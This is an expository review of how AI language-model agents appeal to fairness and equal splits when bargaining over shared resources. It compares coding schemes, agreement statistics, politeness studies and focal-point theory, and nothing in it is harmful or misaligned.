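# Fairness appeals in bargaining between AI agents: when talk of equal shares justifies an allocation

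## How a bargaining game between AI agents works

AI agents are language models that act in a game or task by sending messages and submitting decisions. When two of them have to divide something, they often agree on a division by calling it fair. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) gives an example from a game in which two agents bought silicon from a shared supply of ten units. One agent wrote "I agree to 5/5 this round to keep things fair". The other wrote "Let's do 5/5 this round for fairness". Each then bought five units.

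Neither message includes what five units would earn either agent. Both agents may have been able to make full use of five units, or one may have needed six to finish anything while the other needed only four. In the second case, the even split left one agent unable to finish anything with the units it bought. A fairness appeal is explicit language of fairness, equality or compromise in support of a plan. The exchange raises the question of when such an appeal justifies the allocation that two agents adopt.

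Similar talk occurs when agents trade real goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which agents running on the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees and closed 186 deals. In one deal, the seller's agent asked for about $75 for a folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and the seller's agent proposed to split the difference at $65. In another run of the same market, with a weaker model acting for the seller, the same buyer got the same bike for $38. Whether a midpoint is sensible depends on the two offers, and these are hard to judge for a bike because nobody knows exactly what it is worth to each person. In a game with known payoffs, researchers can compute the best available division and compare it with the one the agents chose.

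### The terms

Both cases involve bargaining with private information, meaning each party knows something about its own needs or limits that the other does not. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer's agent whose user hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. The agent needs the $1,000 limit to know when to walk away, but a seller who learned it would ask for more. Secrecy can also hurt both parties, because if they don't know each other's values, they can miss a trade that would benefit both.

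Before deciding, the parties can usually talk. Cheap talk consists of messages that do not directly affect payoffs and bind nobody, and Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, adds that the listener cannot verify them. Such talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine a job applicant who knows her own ability when the firm does not. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. If one job pays better and she would take it whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing from what she says. With a moderate conflict of interest, vague statements can still be credible where precise ones are not. Farrell and Rabin conclude that cheap talk often matters but does not generally lead to efficiency. In Farrell's earlier model, where two sides both gain from coordinating but favour different outcomes,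 talk helps them coordinate some of the time, but even a small conflict rules out complete success.

An allocation specifies how much of each resource each party gets. An equal split gives each party the same quantity of a resource, whatever it is worth to them. A joint optimum is an allocation with the highest total reward the parties could reach, and efficiency is the total they did reach divided by that maximum. An allocation is Pareto-optimal if no change could help one party without hurting the other. This is a weaker condition than being a joint optimum, as a worked example below shows.

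### The rules

In the shared-pool negotiation game of Yao and colleagues, two agents buy from a pool that holds 10 units of one resource, 10 of a second and 6 of a third, at prices of 1, 1.5 and 3 per unit. The resources' names vary from game to game (wood, stone and gold in one, silicon, fiber and quantum in another) so that associations with particular words do not affect the results. Each agent may buy at most two of the three resources per round. Each has a budget of 18 per round, enough to buy the whole supply of any single resource, so their purchases can easily conflict.

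Each agent has three private projects. Each project needs a fixed mix of resources and pays a fixed reward every time the agent completes it. Resources have no value in themselves and leftover money is worthless, so an agent whose purchase completes no project earns zero.

Each of the game's four rounds begins with talk. The agents take turns and may send up to five messages each, in which they can describe their projects, make proposals, or mislead. The sample reply in the instructions shows an agent planning to bluff. Each agent also writes private reasoning that the other cannot see. Either agent may end the talk early by submitting a purchase, and neither sees the other's order before placing its own. If the two orders together exceed the supply of any resource, the round is an overdraw and both agents get nothing. Otherwise, each collects the reward from its completed projects. Both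 then see what the other bought, but not what it earned, and the next round starts with a fresh pool and a fresh budget.

The researchers instruct each agent to maximise its own cumulative reward. They do not instruct the agents to be fair or to achieve a high joint total, so the agents talk about equal shares without being told to. The researchers use the joint optimum as a benchmark for judging the results.

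Yao and colleagues work out that the game requires at least three messages. One agent describes its projects, the other uses that description to propose a specific allocation, and the first checks the proposal against its own projects and then confirms or counters it. This minimum holds even when the agents' interests do not clash, because there may be several good plans and both agents must pick the same one. Haggling over who concedes what takes additional messages.

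### The compatibility ratio

Some pairs of projects are compatible, while others compete for the same materials. Yao and colleagues measure this with the compatibility ratio, which divides the highest joint reward, M, by the sum of what each agent could earn with the pool to itself, V₁ + V₂. At a ratio of 1.0, both agents can get their best result at once. Lower values mean more conflict.

One of their published scenarios, with wood, stone and gold as the resource names, looks like this:

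| | Agent 1 needs | Reward | Agent 2 needs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 3 stone | 9 | 3 gold | 1 |
| Project B | 3 stone, 2 gold | 4 | 3 stone, 1 wood | 9 |
| Project C | 2 gold, 1 wood | 1 | 2 stone | 4 |

Agent 1 alone would run project A three times and earn 27 points. Agent 2 alone would run project B three times and also earn 27, for a sum of 54. But the six runs would take 18 stone, and the pool holds 10. The two agents earn the most together when one gets nine stone and earns 27 points, while the other earns 2 points from what remains. So M is 29, and the ratio is 29/54, or 0.54.

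If Agent 1 takes six stone and Agent 2 takes four, they earn 18 and 9, a total of 27, so efficiency is 27/29, or about 93%. This allocation is Pareto-optimal because neither agent can earn more unless the other gives up a run, but it is not the joint optimum, in which they earn 27 and 2. Many people would still prefer 18 and 9, but efficiency does not reflect that preference because it measures only the total.

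Repetition reduces the conflict. If the agents play this scenario twice and swap roles, each ends up with 29 points, which is both equal and jointly optimal. Yao and colleagues designed their scenarios to allow this. Both agents have the same maximum when alone, and the joint optimum can favour either of them equally. An agent that accepts the smaller share in one round can therefore ask for the larger share in the next, although its partner does not have to agree.

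### Models and conditions

The scenarios have ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0. Yao and colleagues crossed these three levels with two other factors, making twelve conditions. The partner either stayed the same or appeared to change, which the researchers achieved by wiping one agent's memory after every round. The projects either stayed fixed or changed each round. Three models played: Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI and Qwen 3.5 Flash from Alibaba. Each played against a copy of itself and each of the others, which gives six pairings. With ten games per pairing and condition, the study comprises 720 games and 2,880 rounds.

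None of the three models was a flagship, and by late 2026 all were well behind the leading ones. A model's strength affects how well it bargains. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over supply contracts, where only the buyer knew the state of demand. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the weakest tier of models captured 91.0% of the surplus the two sides could have created, while the flagships captured 98.9%. The weakest tier also accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of cases, while the flagships never accepted such contracts.

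Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini and several newer ones. In their resource-trading game, two copies of GPT-6 Sol reached 97.7% of the maximum joint gain when each knew only how the other ranked the goods. When each knew the other's exact values, the figure fell to 90.8%, and the agents made more counteroffers that raised their own gain but reduced the total. The same change raised Claude Sonnet 5's figure from 72.1% to 85.6%. Agents in that game exchange goods they already hold and cannot overdraw a common pool, so these percentages do not carry over to the shared-pool game. They are still a reason to treat the rates that Yao and colleagues report as facts about the three models tested, since stronger models may well improve on some of those rates.

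### Two baselines

A pair of agents might do badly simply because the arithmetic is too hard for them. To rule this out, Yao and colleagues gave single agents full information about both sets of projects and asked for the best joint allocation. They kept only scenarios that every model in the main study solved at the first attempt. Because the scenarios were selected this way, the perfect solo record is little evidence of how well these models would do on arbitrary ones. It does mean that when a pair misses the optimum, the models could have found it given full information.

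The pair may also fall short of the solo agent because the conversation went wrong, or because one agent held out for a larger share of a smaller total. A solo agent's only goal is the joint total, whereas each agent in a pair has its own reward. Yao and colleagues leave separating these causes to future work.

Some evidence suggests that conversation alone can make agents perform worse, even when their goals don't conflict. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models small mazes to solve, using two copies of each map that each hid about half the cells. They gave both copies to a single agent, or one copy each to two instances of the same model that shared a goal and had to agree on every move. Virtually all the models did reliably worse in pairs. In one case, one agent read the coordinates as row and column while the other read them as column and row.

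In the second baseline, Yao and colleagues had each model play against a copy of itself without any messages. After each round, each agent still saw what the other had bought, so they had some chance to adjust. The comparison below averages over the three models, which played against their own copies in both cases.

| Compatibility ratio | Efficiency without talk | Efficiency with talk | Rounds free of overdraw, without talk | Rounds free of overdraw, with talk |
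|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

The no-talk sample is small, with 32 rounds for each combination of model, partner condition and ratio, but the differences are too large to be due to a few rounds.

Talk helps a lot under conflict, though this was not guaranteed. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) studied an earlier kind of trained agent that divided items with a partner, and found that self-interested agents did not use a cheap-talk channel effectively. Language models have an advantage because they already share a language in which "half each" means something. Farrell and Rabin make the same point about people, who start with the usual meaning of words and then consider whether the speaker has a reason to lie.

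The table also shows roughly where the gain comes from. An overdrawn round has an efficiency of zero, so dividing efficiency by the share of rounds without overdraw approximates the average efficiency of those rounds. At a ratio of 0.5, this is about 83% without talk and 91% with it. Talk improved these allocations somewhat, but its much larger effect was that far more rounds avoided overdraw, because the agents stopped ordering the same ten units.

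## What counts as a fairness appeal and what is only politeness

The no-talk baseline shows that messages help two agents share a pool, but not which messages help. To study fairness appeals, researchers need a rule for finding them in a transcript and separating them from politeness, meaning courteous or friendly language that gives no reason for choosing one allocation over another.

Yao and colleagues wrote such a rule for an LLM judge, a language model that labels transcripts according to written rules. A language model first proposed names for the patterns it found in the games, and human reviewers merged these into eight labels, including the fairness appeal. The judge for this label, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each game in full, including the purchases and rewards, then marked which rounds contained a fairness appeal and which agent made it.

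### The 2026 rule

A round gets the label only if an agent's message meets three conditions. The message must refer explicitly to fairness, equality, balance, a fair share, an equal split, compromise or equitable treatment. It must use that language to propose, justify, evaluate or finalise a plan. And the appeal must bear on the coordination problem, not just make the conversation pleasant.

The word list covers some unequal offers, because it includes "compromise". An agent that offers to take six units instead of eight "as a compromise" meets the first condition. In another game, two agents each wanted six of the ten units of stone. One asked "How about a middle ground: stone=5 each?" and the other replied that this sounded reasonable. Neither used a word on the list, although "middle ground" means much the same as "compromise", so the exchange counts only if the reader accepts synonyms.

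The second condition covers evaluating or finalising a plan as well as proposing one. "Seven for you isn't balanced" evaluates a plan, so an agent can make a fairness appeal while rejecting an offer. "I'm confirming our even split" finalises one. The third condition excludes remarks such as "I always try to be fair to my partners, good luck!", which mention fairness but don't support a plan.

Yao and colleagues also list cases that the judge should leave out, such as a bare "sounds fair", which English speakers often use to mean "all right". The phrase counts only if it anchors or justifies a concrete choice, as in "Sounds fair, so I'll buy five stone."

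An equal split proposed without fairness language does not count either, so that the talk and the allocation can be measured separately. If every proposal of five units each counted as a fairness appeal, it would be impossible to measure how often equal splits come with such appeals, because all of them would by definition.

Fairness language in an agent's private reasoning also does not count as an appeal, because the partner cannot see it or respond to it. In one round, a GPT-5 Mini agent wrote in its hidden notes that it would "accept their fair proposal and finalize", but its public message was "That works for me - I accept your split." This acceptance does not count.

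The judge does not decide whether the agent was sincere or whether the plan was good. Agents in this game may bluff, and public messages are weak evidence of what an agent intends. Researchers can compute the plan's quality exactly from the projects, so a judge's opinion would only add error. It would also distort later comparisons, because if the judge applied the label only to wasteful plans, fairness appeals would go with low efficiency by definition. Yao and colleagues therefore wait until a later step to diagnose perfunctory fairness, in which agents adopt an equal division as a shortcut although a better joint allocation was available. That step compares the language with the purchases, the efficiency and whether the agents verified the full allocation.

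Judging whether a plan is fair would be harder still, because there are several standards. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) sets out two of the main ones. An allocation is envy-free if nobody prefers another party's share to their own. It is proportional if each of *n* parties gets at least 1/*n* of the value it places on the whole supply. The paper assumes that the values of items add up, in which case every envy-free allocation is also proportional. Values don't add up this way in the shared-pool game, so an envy-free split may not be proportional. Suppose two agents take five stone each, and one of them needs six to finish anything. Either share of five would be worthless to that agent, so it doesn't envy the other. But it could have earned something with all ten, and zero is less than half of that, so the split is not proportional.

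A judge's own sense of fairness would not be enough to decide what counts as a fairness appeal. Han and colleagues gave seven models division problems that 150 people had answered in a 2025 study by Hosseini and colleagues. Each question asked whether the respondent would accept a given share or, in some versions, keep it rather than swap it. The models matched individual human answers in only 55% to 67% of cases, and the people often disagreed with one another.

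### Two schemes for human talk

Researchers coded fairness language between people long before they applied the idea to AI agents. *Walking the Talk in Multiparty Bargaining* (McGinn, Milkman and Nöth, 2009) analysed 194 games in which three people played firms that could merge. The players could see all the payoffs and chat freely by text. If all three firms merged, the players had to divide 400 points.

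Three raters coded each message, counting it as fairness talk if it used the word "fair" or a synonym, or if it proposed or mentioned an equal division of points between two or more players. Under the second criterion, "do y'all wanna split 3-ways?" counts even though it gives no reason. McGinn and colleagues wanted to know whether such talk moves groups towards equal payoffs, and defined a fair outcome as an equal one. That definition makes sense in their game, where points convert directly into money, but would make less sense in the shared-pool game, where five units each can mean 20 points for one agent and none for the other.

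The raters coded social talk separately, including greetings, chit-chat and questions about other players' lives, such as whether they had plans for Thanksgiving. A message counted as chit-chat only if it served no purpose in the task. This separates small talk from bargaining, but there is no code for courtesy within an offer. For example, "Would you kindly consider a three-way split?" counts as fairness talk, and the word "kindly" is not recorded.

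In *CaSiNo*, Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) built their labelling scheme from 1,030 negotiations between online workers who played neighbours at a campsite. Each pair divided three packages of food, three of water and three of firewood. Each person had a private ranking of the three goods, which made a package worth five, four or three points. Three annotators labelled 4,615 utterances from 396 of these dialogues and could give an utterance several labels.

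Chawla and colleagues label fairness appeals "Vouch-Fairness", which they define as a callout to fairness for personal benefit. The appeal can be explicit, as in "this deal is not fair", or implicit. Their main example, "That would leave me with no water", doesn't mention fairness or propose a division. They class the label as "proself", meaning it serves the speaker's own interests. Small talk, empathy and attempts at coordination have separate "prosocial" labels.

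Because of this division, a friendly proposal to share usually falls outside Vouch-Fairness. In a dialogue that Chawla and colleagues print, one player says water matters to both of them and suggests "maybe we can split that". The annotators labelled this as coordination. When Chawla and colleagues correlate Vouch-Fairness with points scored, the label they use mostly covers people defending their own share.

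### Where the schemes disagree

Six made-up utterances from a game where two players divide ten units of stone show how much the three schemes differ. The classifications follow from the written definitions and published examples, but real annotators might differ on some of them.

| Utterance | Fairness appeal (2026) | Fairness talk (2009) | Vouch-Fairness (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Seven for you isn't fair. Let's take five each." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
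| "Five for you and five for me?" | No: no fairness language | Yes: equal division | No: coordination |
| "That would leave me with no stone." | No: no fairness language | No | Yes: implicit complaint |
| "Sounds fair." | No: generic agreement | Yes: uses "fair" | Probably: accepts a deal as fair |
| "As a compromise, I'll take six and you take four." | Yes: "compromise" | No: unequal, and no synonym of "fair" | No: coordination |
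| "Thanks, it's been lovely talking to you!" | No | No: social talk | No: small talk |

The schemes agree only on the open complaint about seven units and on the thank-you. The two schemes for human talk each count three of the six utterances, but not the same three. Percentages from different schemes therefore cannot be compared directly, even if both papers call their measure "fairness".

The disagreement over "Sounds fair" has a parallel in real data. For a second experiment, McGinn and colleagues chose 13 messages that all three raters had coded as fairness talk, including "That's fair" and "Split or quit!" The second message has no fairness word and sounds more like an ultimatum. Yao and colleagues label threats separately, and under their rules it would probably get only that label.

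The schemes also differ in the unit they label. McGinn and colleagues coded single messages and Chawla and colleagues coded single utterances, while the judge in the shared-pool game labelled whole rounds of up to ten messages. A round with one passing appeal therefore counts the same as a round in which both agents talk about fairness in every message.

### How well coders agree

Yao and colleagues checked the judge against human labels on 40 rounds from ten games. The human labels marked a fairness appeal in 20% of the rounds, and the judge marked one in 27.5%. Cohen's kappa was 0.66. Kappa measures how often two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

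κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who marked 20% and 27.5% of rounds at random would agree on 63.5% of rounds, with both marking 5.5% and both leaving 58% unmarked. A kappa of 0.66 then implies that the judge and the human labels agreed on 35 of the 40 rounds, or 87.5%.

The human labelers marked eight rounds and the judge marked eleven. Since they agreed on 35 rounds, both must have marked the same seven, with four more marked only by the judge and one only by the humans. So the judge found nearly all the appeals that people found, but more than a third of the rounds it marked had no human support. If this pattern held across all 2,880 rounds, the judge's total would be more than a third higher than a human count.

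Forty rounds are too few to be confident of that. Changing a single human label could move kappa by about 0.08, and rounds from the same game are likely to resemble each other. Agreement on which agent had made the appeal was somewhat lower, with kappas of 0.55 for the first agent and 0.63 for the second. The judge credited the second agent with appeals in 15% of rounds, twice the rate in the human labels. Rates for whole rounds are therefore safer to use than claims about who appealed to fairness.

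Chawla and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 for Vouch-Fairness, based on ten dialogues with about 120 utterances in total. Alpha, which can handle more than two annotators, is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vouch-Fairness applied to about 9.5% of all the labelled utterances, so a sample of 120 would contain around eleven cases.

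The kappa of 0.66 measures agreement between a language model and human labels, while the alpha of 0.62 measures agreement among three people, all researchers on the project. In the same campsite data, alpha was 0.81 for small talk, which is easy to recognise, but only 0.42 for empathy and for coordination. Because of this low agreement, Chawla and colleagues left both labels out of their analysis. Their results therefore exclude coordination, the label that covers friendly proposals to share.

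McGinn and colleagues report that raters agreed 74.4% of the time on fairness talk, the lowest rate among their four relevant categories, compared with 92.1% across all their coding. The 74.4% is not corrected for chance, and they do not specify which messages it covers. Each game had about one fairness message, against 3.6 of competitive reasoning and four of social talk, so at most about one message in nine was fairness talk. If three raters applied a label that rarely and at random, all three would still agree on about 69% of messages, because they would leave most messages unmarked. The reported rate is therefore barely better than chance if it is the share of all messages on which the three raters agreed, but fairly good if it covers only messages that at least one rater marked as fairness talk. McGinn and colleagues used the majority label where raters disagreed, and the messages in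 their second experiment all had unanimous labels.

### Varying courtesy and reasons separately

In principle, a coding rule can separate politeness from reasons. Experiments can also vary one while keeping the other fixed, to test whether other agents respond to them differently.

Binkyte (2025), in *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, ran a pilot in which one GPT-4 agent proposed how to divide ten tokens and another accepted or rejected the offer. The proposer's tone was either respectful or dismissive, and its explanation was either clear or vague. Binkyte also varied the split (5:5, 6:4 or 7:3) and described the setting as either collaborative or competitive, then ran each of the 24 conditions five times. The responding agent rated the respect and the explanation from 1 to 5 before it decided.

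The results for the 40 equal offers, averaged over the two settings, were as follows:

| Tone | Explanation | Respect rating | Explanation rating | Offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful | Clear | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10 of 10 |
| Respectful | Vague | 4.9 | 2.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Dismissive | Clear | 2.7 | 3.9 | 6 of 10 |
| Dismissive | Vague | 2.2 | 1.7 | 7 of 10 |

GPT-4's ratings largely separated respect from explanation. A polite message with a poor reason scored high on respect and low on explanation, and a rude message with a good reason got the reverse scores. But the same kind of clear explanation scored lower when the tone was dismissive.

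Tone affected acceptance of equal offers more than explanation did. The responding agent accepted all 20 respectful equal offers but only 13 of the 20 dismissive ones. It accepted 16 of the 20 with a clear explanation and 17 of the 20 with a vague one. Courtesy did little to get unequal offers accepted. The agent accepted three of the 40 offers at 6:4 and none at 7:3. Those three were all respectful, clearly explained and made in the collaborative setting.

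Binkyte concludes from a decision-tree model that explanations mattered more than tone in the competitive setting, but the acceptance counts do not support this. The agent accepted no unequal offers in that setting, so all the variation comes from the 20 equal offers. Of these, it accepted all ten respectful offers and five of the ten dismissive ones. When the same 20 offers are grouped by explanation, it accepted eight of the ten with clear explanations and seven of the ten with vague ones.

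Some of the rejected messages were fairness appeals. One proposer announced "this is how it's going to be", offered five tokens each and called it "a fair division, considering the tasks we're each handling". The responding agent rejected the offer in both settings because of its tone. This message would satisfy the 2026 rule even though it is impolite. Some of the polite messages also appealed to fairness, but to justify a 6:4 split.

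A serious limitation of the pilot is that Binkyte instructed the responding agent to assess how respectful and how well justified each offer was. The competitive version of the prompt also required any gain to be "properly justified". An agent with these instructions can be expected to react to rudeness, so the result does not show that agents would do so unprompted. The dismissive messages also differed in content. The proposer that spoke of "a fair division" added that its own tasks were the most complex and critical, and the responding agent objected to this claim as well as to the tone. The pilot also used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and ran each condition only five times.

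Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, controlled the content much more tightly, though in a different kind of game. Seven agents played Werewolf, in which most players try to identify two hidden enemies by talking and voting. The researchers saved each game at the start of every day, rewrote one player's messages, and had the agents replay that day. Automated checks confirmed that each rewritten message kept the same target, recommended action and reasons. A blunt message told another player to vote against a suspect and explained why. The friendly version gave the same explanation and added "let's stick together on this one."

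Language models can respond differently to the same text, so Li and colleagues also replayed each day with the original wording. About 16% of votes changed even then. Across 2,890 replays in the politeness experiment, including these controls, making messages friendlier or blunter had no detectable effect on votes. Trust ratings on a ten-point scale moved by no more than 0.01 points beyond the change in the controls. Nobody had told these agents to assess tone, which may explain much of the difference from Binkyte's results. But the games used a single DeepSeek model, and the agents were voting in Werewolf rather than dividing resources.

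Li and colleagues also found it hard to change a message's tone without changing its meaning. Two researchers reviewed 52 messages and agreed well on which kind of politeness each one used (kappa = 0.77), but poorly on whether the rewritten messages kept their meaning (kappa = 0.14), mainly because one researcher saw far more losses than the other. The problem was worst for hints, which make their point indirectly. Both researchers thought the meaning had survived in only 8% of them, so the team left hints out of the main experiment. A hint such as "some people would find an even split more comfortable" would be just as hard for a fairness coder to classify, because the same words express both the courtesy and the reason.

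### Politeness in English and Korean bargaining

Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, measured politeness in bargaining. Two copies of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash haggled over 12 second-hand goods and housing listings, in English or in Korean. The buyer was instructed to be cooperative, neutral or headstrong, and the seller either was told it needed cash quickly or had no such instruction. Three runs of each combination gave 432 negotiations, 430 of them usable. Each turn contained a message, a formal action such as an offer or a rejection, and usually a price, so Eom and Khandwekar could follow the offers without interpreting the wording.

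A separate model, Qwen3.7 Flash, labelled the politeness of each turn using the categories that Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson proposed in 1987. In their theory, acts such as refusals and criticism threaten a person's "face", or public self-image. A speaker can perform such an act bluntly, soften it with friendliness and solidarity (positive politeness) or with hedging and deference (negative politeness), or only hint at it (going "off the record"). In bargaining, nearly every counteroffer threatens the other party's face a little.

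| | Buyers, English | Buyers, Korean | Sellers, English | Sellers, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a face-threatening act | 90.4% | 91.6% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Share of those acts softened in any way | 44.9% | 51.6% | 3.6% | 11.7% |
| Share softened with friendliness | 5.3% | 14.6% | 0.7% | 4.5% |
| Share softened with hedging or deference | 39.6% | 36.9% | 3.0% | 7.1% |

The agents threatened each other's face about equally often in both languages, but they softened the threats more often in Korean. For buyers, the increase came entirely from friendliness, and they hedged slightly less. Sellers were blunt in both languages, though less so in Korean.

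The Korean negotiations also ended in agreement more often, in 77.3% of cases compared with 52.5% in English. Buyers opened with almost the same offers in both languages. The difference arose later, when sellers in the Korean negotiations conceded an extra 35% of the distance between the buyer's and the seller's private target prices. Cooperative buyers reached a deal 98.6% of the time in either language, so the difference came from the other two types. Neutral buyers reached a deal 25.0% of the time in English and 73.6% in Korean, and headstrong buyers 34.0% and 59.7%.

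In their abstract, Eom and Khandwekar attribute the higher agreement rate to the extra softening, but in the body of the paper they treat the labels as descriptive, which is all the design supports. People made only informal spot checks of the politeness labels, so there is no measure of their reliability like the kappa of 0.66. The instructions were in the same language as the conversation, and "headstrong" may sound milder in the Korean translation. When Qwen3.7 Flash played both roles, agreement was again higher in Korean, by 13.9 percentage points, but the confidence interval extended to zero and nobody labelled those negotiations for politeness.

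None of these labels records whether a turn contains a fairness appeal. A seller who wrote "Let's meet in the middle, that's fair to us both" would be using both positive politeness and a fairness appeal, so a study of either would need to code both. It is also unclear which way the causation runs. Softer refusals may have kept buyers in the conversation, or sellers that were about to lower their price may have phrased their refusals more gently. Rewriting only the sellers' wording and replaying the negotiations, as Li and colleagues did with Werewolf, would help tell these explanations apart.

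## How talk of equal shares helps bargainers agree

In the shared-pool game, talk mainly helped agents avoid overdrawing the pool, which required them to settle on one of many possible divisions. Game theorists study this problem with a demand game, in which two players each claim part of 10 points without seeing the other's claim. Each player gets what it claimed if the claims total 10 or less; otherwise, both get nothing.

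Suppose one player expects the other to claim seven points. The first player's best claim is three, because two would leave a point unclaimed and four would leave both with nothing. If the other player expects a claim of three, its best claim is seven. Neither can gain by changing its claim alone, so this pair of claims is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of six and four, nine and one, and every other exact division, which makes 11 such equilibria in whole points. Both players claiming all 10 points is also an equilibrium, but a bad one, because both get nothing and neither could get more by claiming less on its own.

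Neither player can work out from this what to claim. If each picked a whole number from one to nine at random, their claims would exceed 10 in 44% of games and match it exactly in only 11%. The players' interests also conflict, since every exact division that is better for one is worse for the other.

### Focal points

A focal point is an option that people converge on because it stands out and each expects the other to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in 1960. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each choose a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize only if their numbers match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, but people often succeed because they choose 1, 50 or 100.

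Formally, each player has a salience function that scores every equilibrium by how much it stands out, and the focal point is the equilibrium with the highest score. This helps only if both players give the same equilibrium their highest score, and they may well find different things striking. Symmetry can solve this problem. In the demand game, swapping the players turns seven and three into three and seven, so an argument for one unequal division works just as well for its mirror image. Five and five is the only exact division that stays the same, so two players can both arrive at it even if they would rank the other ten differently.

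Aharon and colleagues tested whether language models have focal points too, using more than 20 models and 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When told to match a partner's answer, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did better on the Nottingham ones. For example, one question offered a choice of prizes: champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People mostly chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate and matched each other less often. On a question about years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number on the list.

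On the Nottingham questions, the models tended to choose central options, meaning those around which the others are symmetric. An equal split is central in this sense, so it may stand out to language models at least as much as it does to people. This is an inference, because none of the questions involved dividing a quantity.

### A bargaining game without messages

Aharon and colleagues also used a game in which the players' interests partly conflict. In the Bargaining Table, two players each have a square on a nine-by-nine board, which also holds several discs worth points. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree about a disc, the player they both named gets its value. If they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

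On one board, five discs are worth 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The two players can divide them without a dispute in 32 ways, and each is an equilibrium. Six of the 32 give both players six points, so two players who both want equal payoffs could still choose different plans and lose points. Giving each disc to the nearer player selects one of the six.

The researchers had GPT-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, play against choices that 93 students had made in an earlier experiment, and compared it with fixed strategies from that experiment. The table shows joint payoffs over ten boards. When both players claimed everything, each lost 20% of the discs' total value, or 20.8 points, so the discs were worth 104 points in total.

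| Players | Joint payoff, strategy in first seat | Joint payoff, strategy in second seat |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-player rule and a student | 65.6 | 75.7 |
| GPT-oss-120B and a student | 60.8 | 61.3 |
| Two students | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| A player that claims every disc and a student | 26.4 | 29.6 |
| Two players that claim every disc | −41.6 | −41.6 |

GPT-oss-120B thus behaved much like the cooperative nearest-player rule, even though it was not told to cooperate. When the researchers told it to maximise its own payoff, its average payoff fell slightly, from 28.5 to 27.3. Model size mattered more, with students averaging 18.8 points when matched with the smaller GPT-oss-20B and 32.0 when matched with the larger model.

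More reasoning did not reliably help in this game or on the multiple-choice questions. On the questions, GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option listed, even though the researchers had shuffled the options. Choosing the first option does not help partners coordinate if they see the options in different orders.

These results seem to conflict with those from the shared-pool game, where agents that could not talk overdrew in most rounds unless their interests were fully compatible. This is probably because both players of the Bargaining Table see the whole board, including what each disc is worth, while agents in the shared-pool game see only their own projects. Two silent agents in the shared-pool game could each have bought half of every resource, but neither could know that the other would take only half, and half might not have been enough to complete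 a project.

### What an appeal to fairness adds

When an agent writes "an even split is fair, so let's take five each," both players know which of the 11 divisions to expect. The proposal needs no enforcement, because if the partner believes it and claims five, the speaker does best by claiming five too. Announcing "I'll take seven" would work the same way if the partner believed it, but the partner can announce seven as well, and the two claims would then be incompatible.

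Appealing to what is "fair" helps bargainers agree because either player could say "We should get the same", and it leads to the same division whoever says it. "I would like more" is equally true of both players, so it cannot favour one over the other.

Refusing an equal split is also harder to justify than refusing an unequal one, because the player has to explain why it should get more than half. A player offered three out of ten only has to point to five and five. *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining* (Lu and Stancsics, 2024) includes a chat between three people dividing 100 points, in which player A had much more bargaining power than the others. A proposed 60 points for itself and 20 for each of the others. When one of them asked whether A was sure, A apologised for having to "squeeze a bit" and proposed 50, 25 and 25. The reply, "hmm not really fair tho", contained no threat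 or counteroffer, but A still moved to 40, 30 and 30.

The three effects are hard to separate because they usually occur together. Lu and Stancsics expected equal splits to be common because they fit a natural idea of fairness and stand out. After running their experiment, they still could not tell how much of the tendency towards equal splits came from a concern for fairness and how much from equal splits being easier to agree on.

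### Fairness messages and equal payoffs

For their first study, McGinn and colleagues used the 194 merger games, in which 117 people each played about five rounds with changing partners. Two firms could merge first and bring in the third later, and the players could make binding offers while they chatted. All three firms merged in one step in 101 games and in two steps in 75, and in the other 18 they never all merged. Players divided the points equally in 57% of the one-step mergers and 1% of the two-step mergers.

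To capture outcomes that were nearly equal, they also measured the distance from an equal split. If the three players earn *a*, *b* and *c* of the 400 points, the distance is:

√[(*a*/400 − 1/3)² + (*b*/400 − 1/3)² + (*c*/400 − 1/3)²]

An equal split has a distance of 0. A division of 140, 130 and 130 has a distance of 0.02, and one of 200, 100 and 100 has a distance of 0.20.

The researchers related these outcomes to the share of each game's messages that contained fairness talk, competitive reasoning or social talk. They controlled for the round and the payoffs that different mergers offered. The results below are for an increase of one standard deviation in each type of talk.

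| Type of talk | Change in distance from equality | Change in odds of an exact equal split |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness talk | −0.013 | 1.9 times as high |
| Competitive reasoning | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Social talk | No reliable change | 1.7 times as high |

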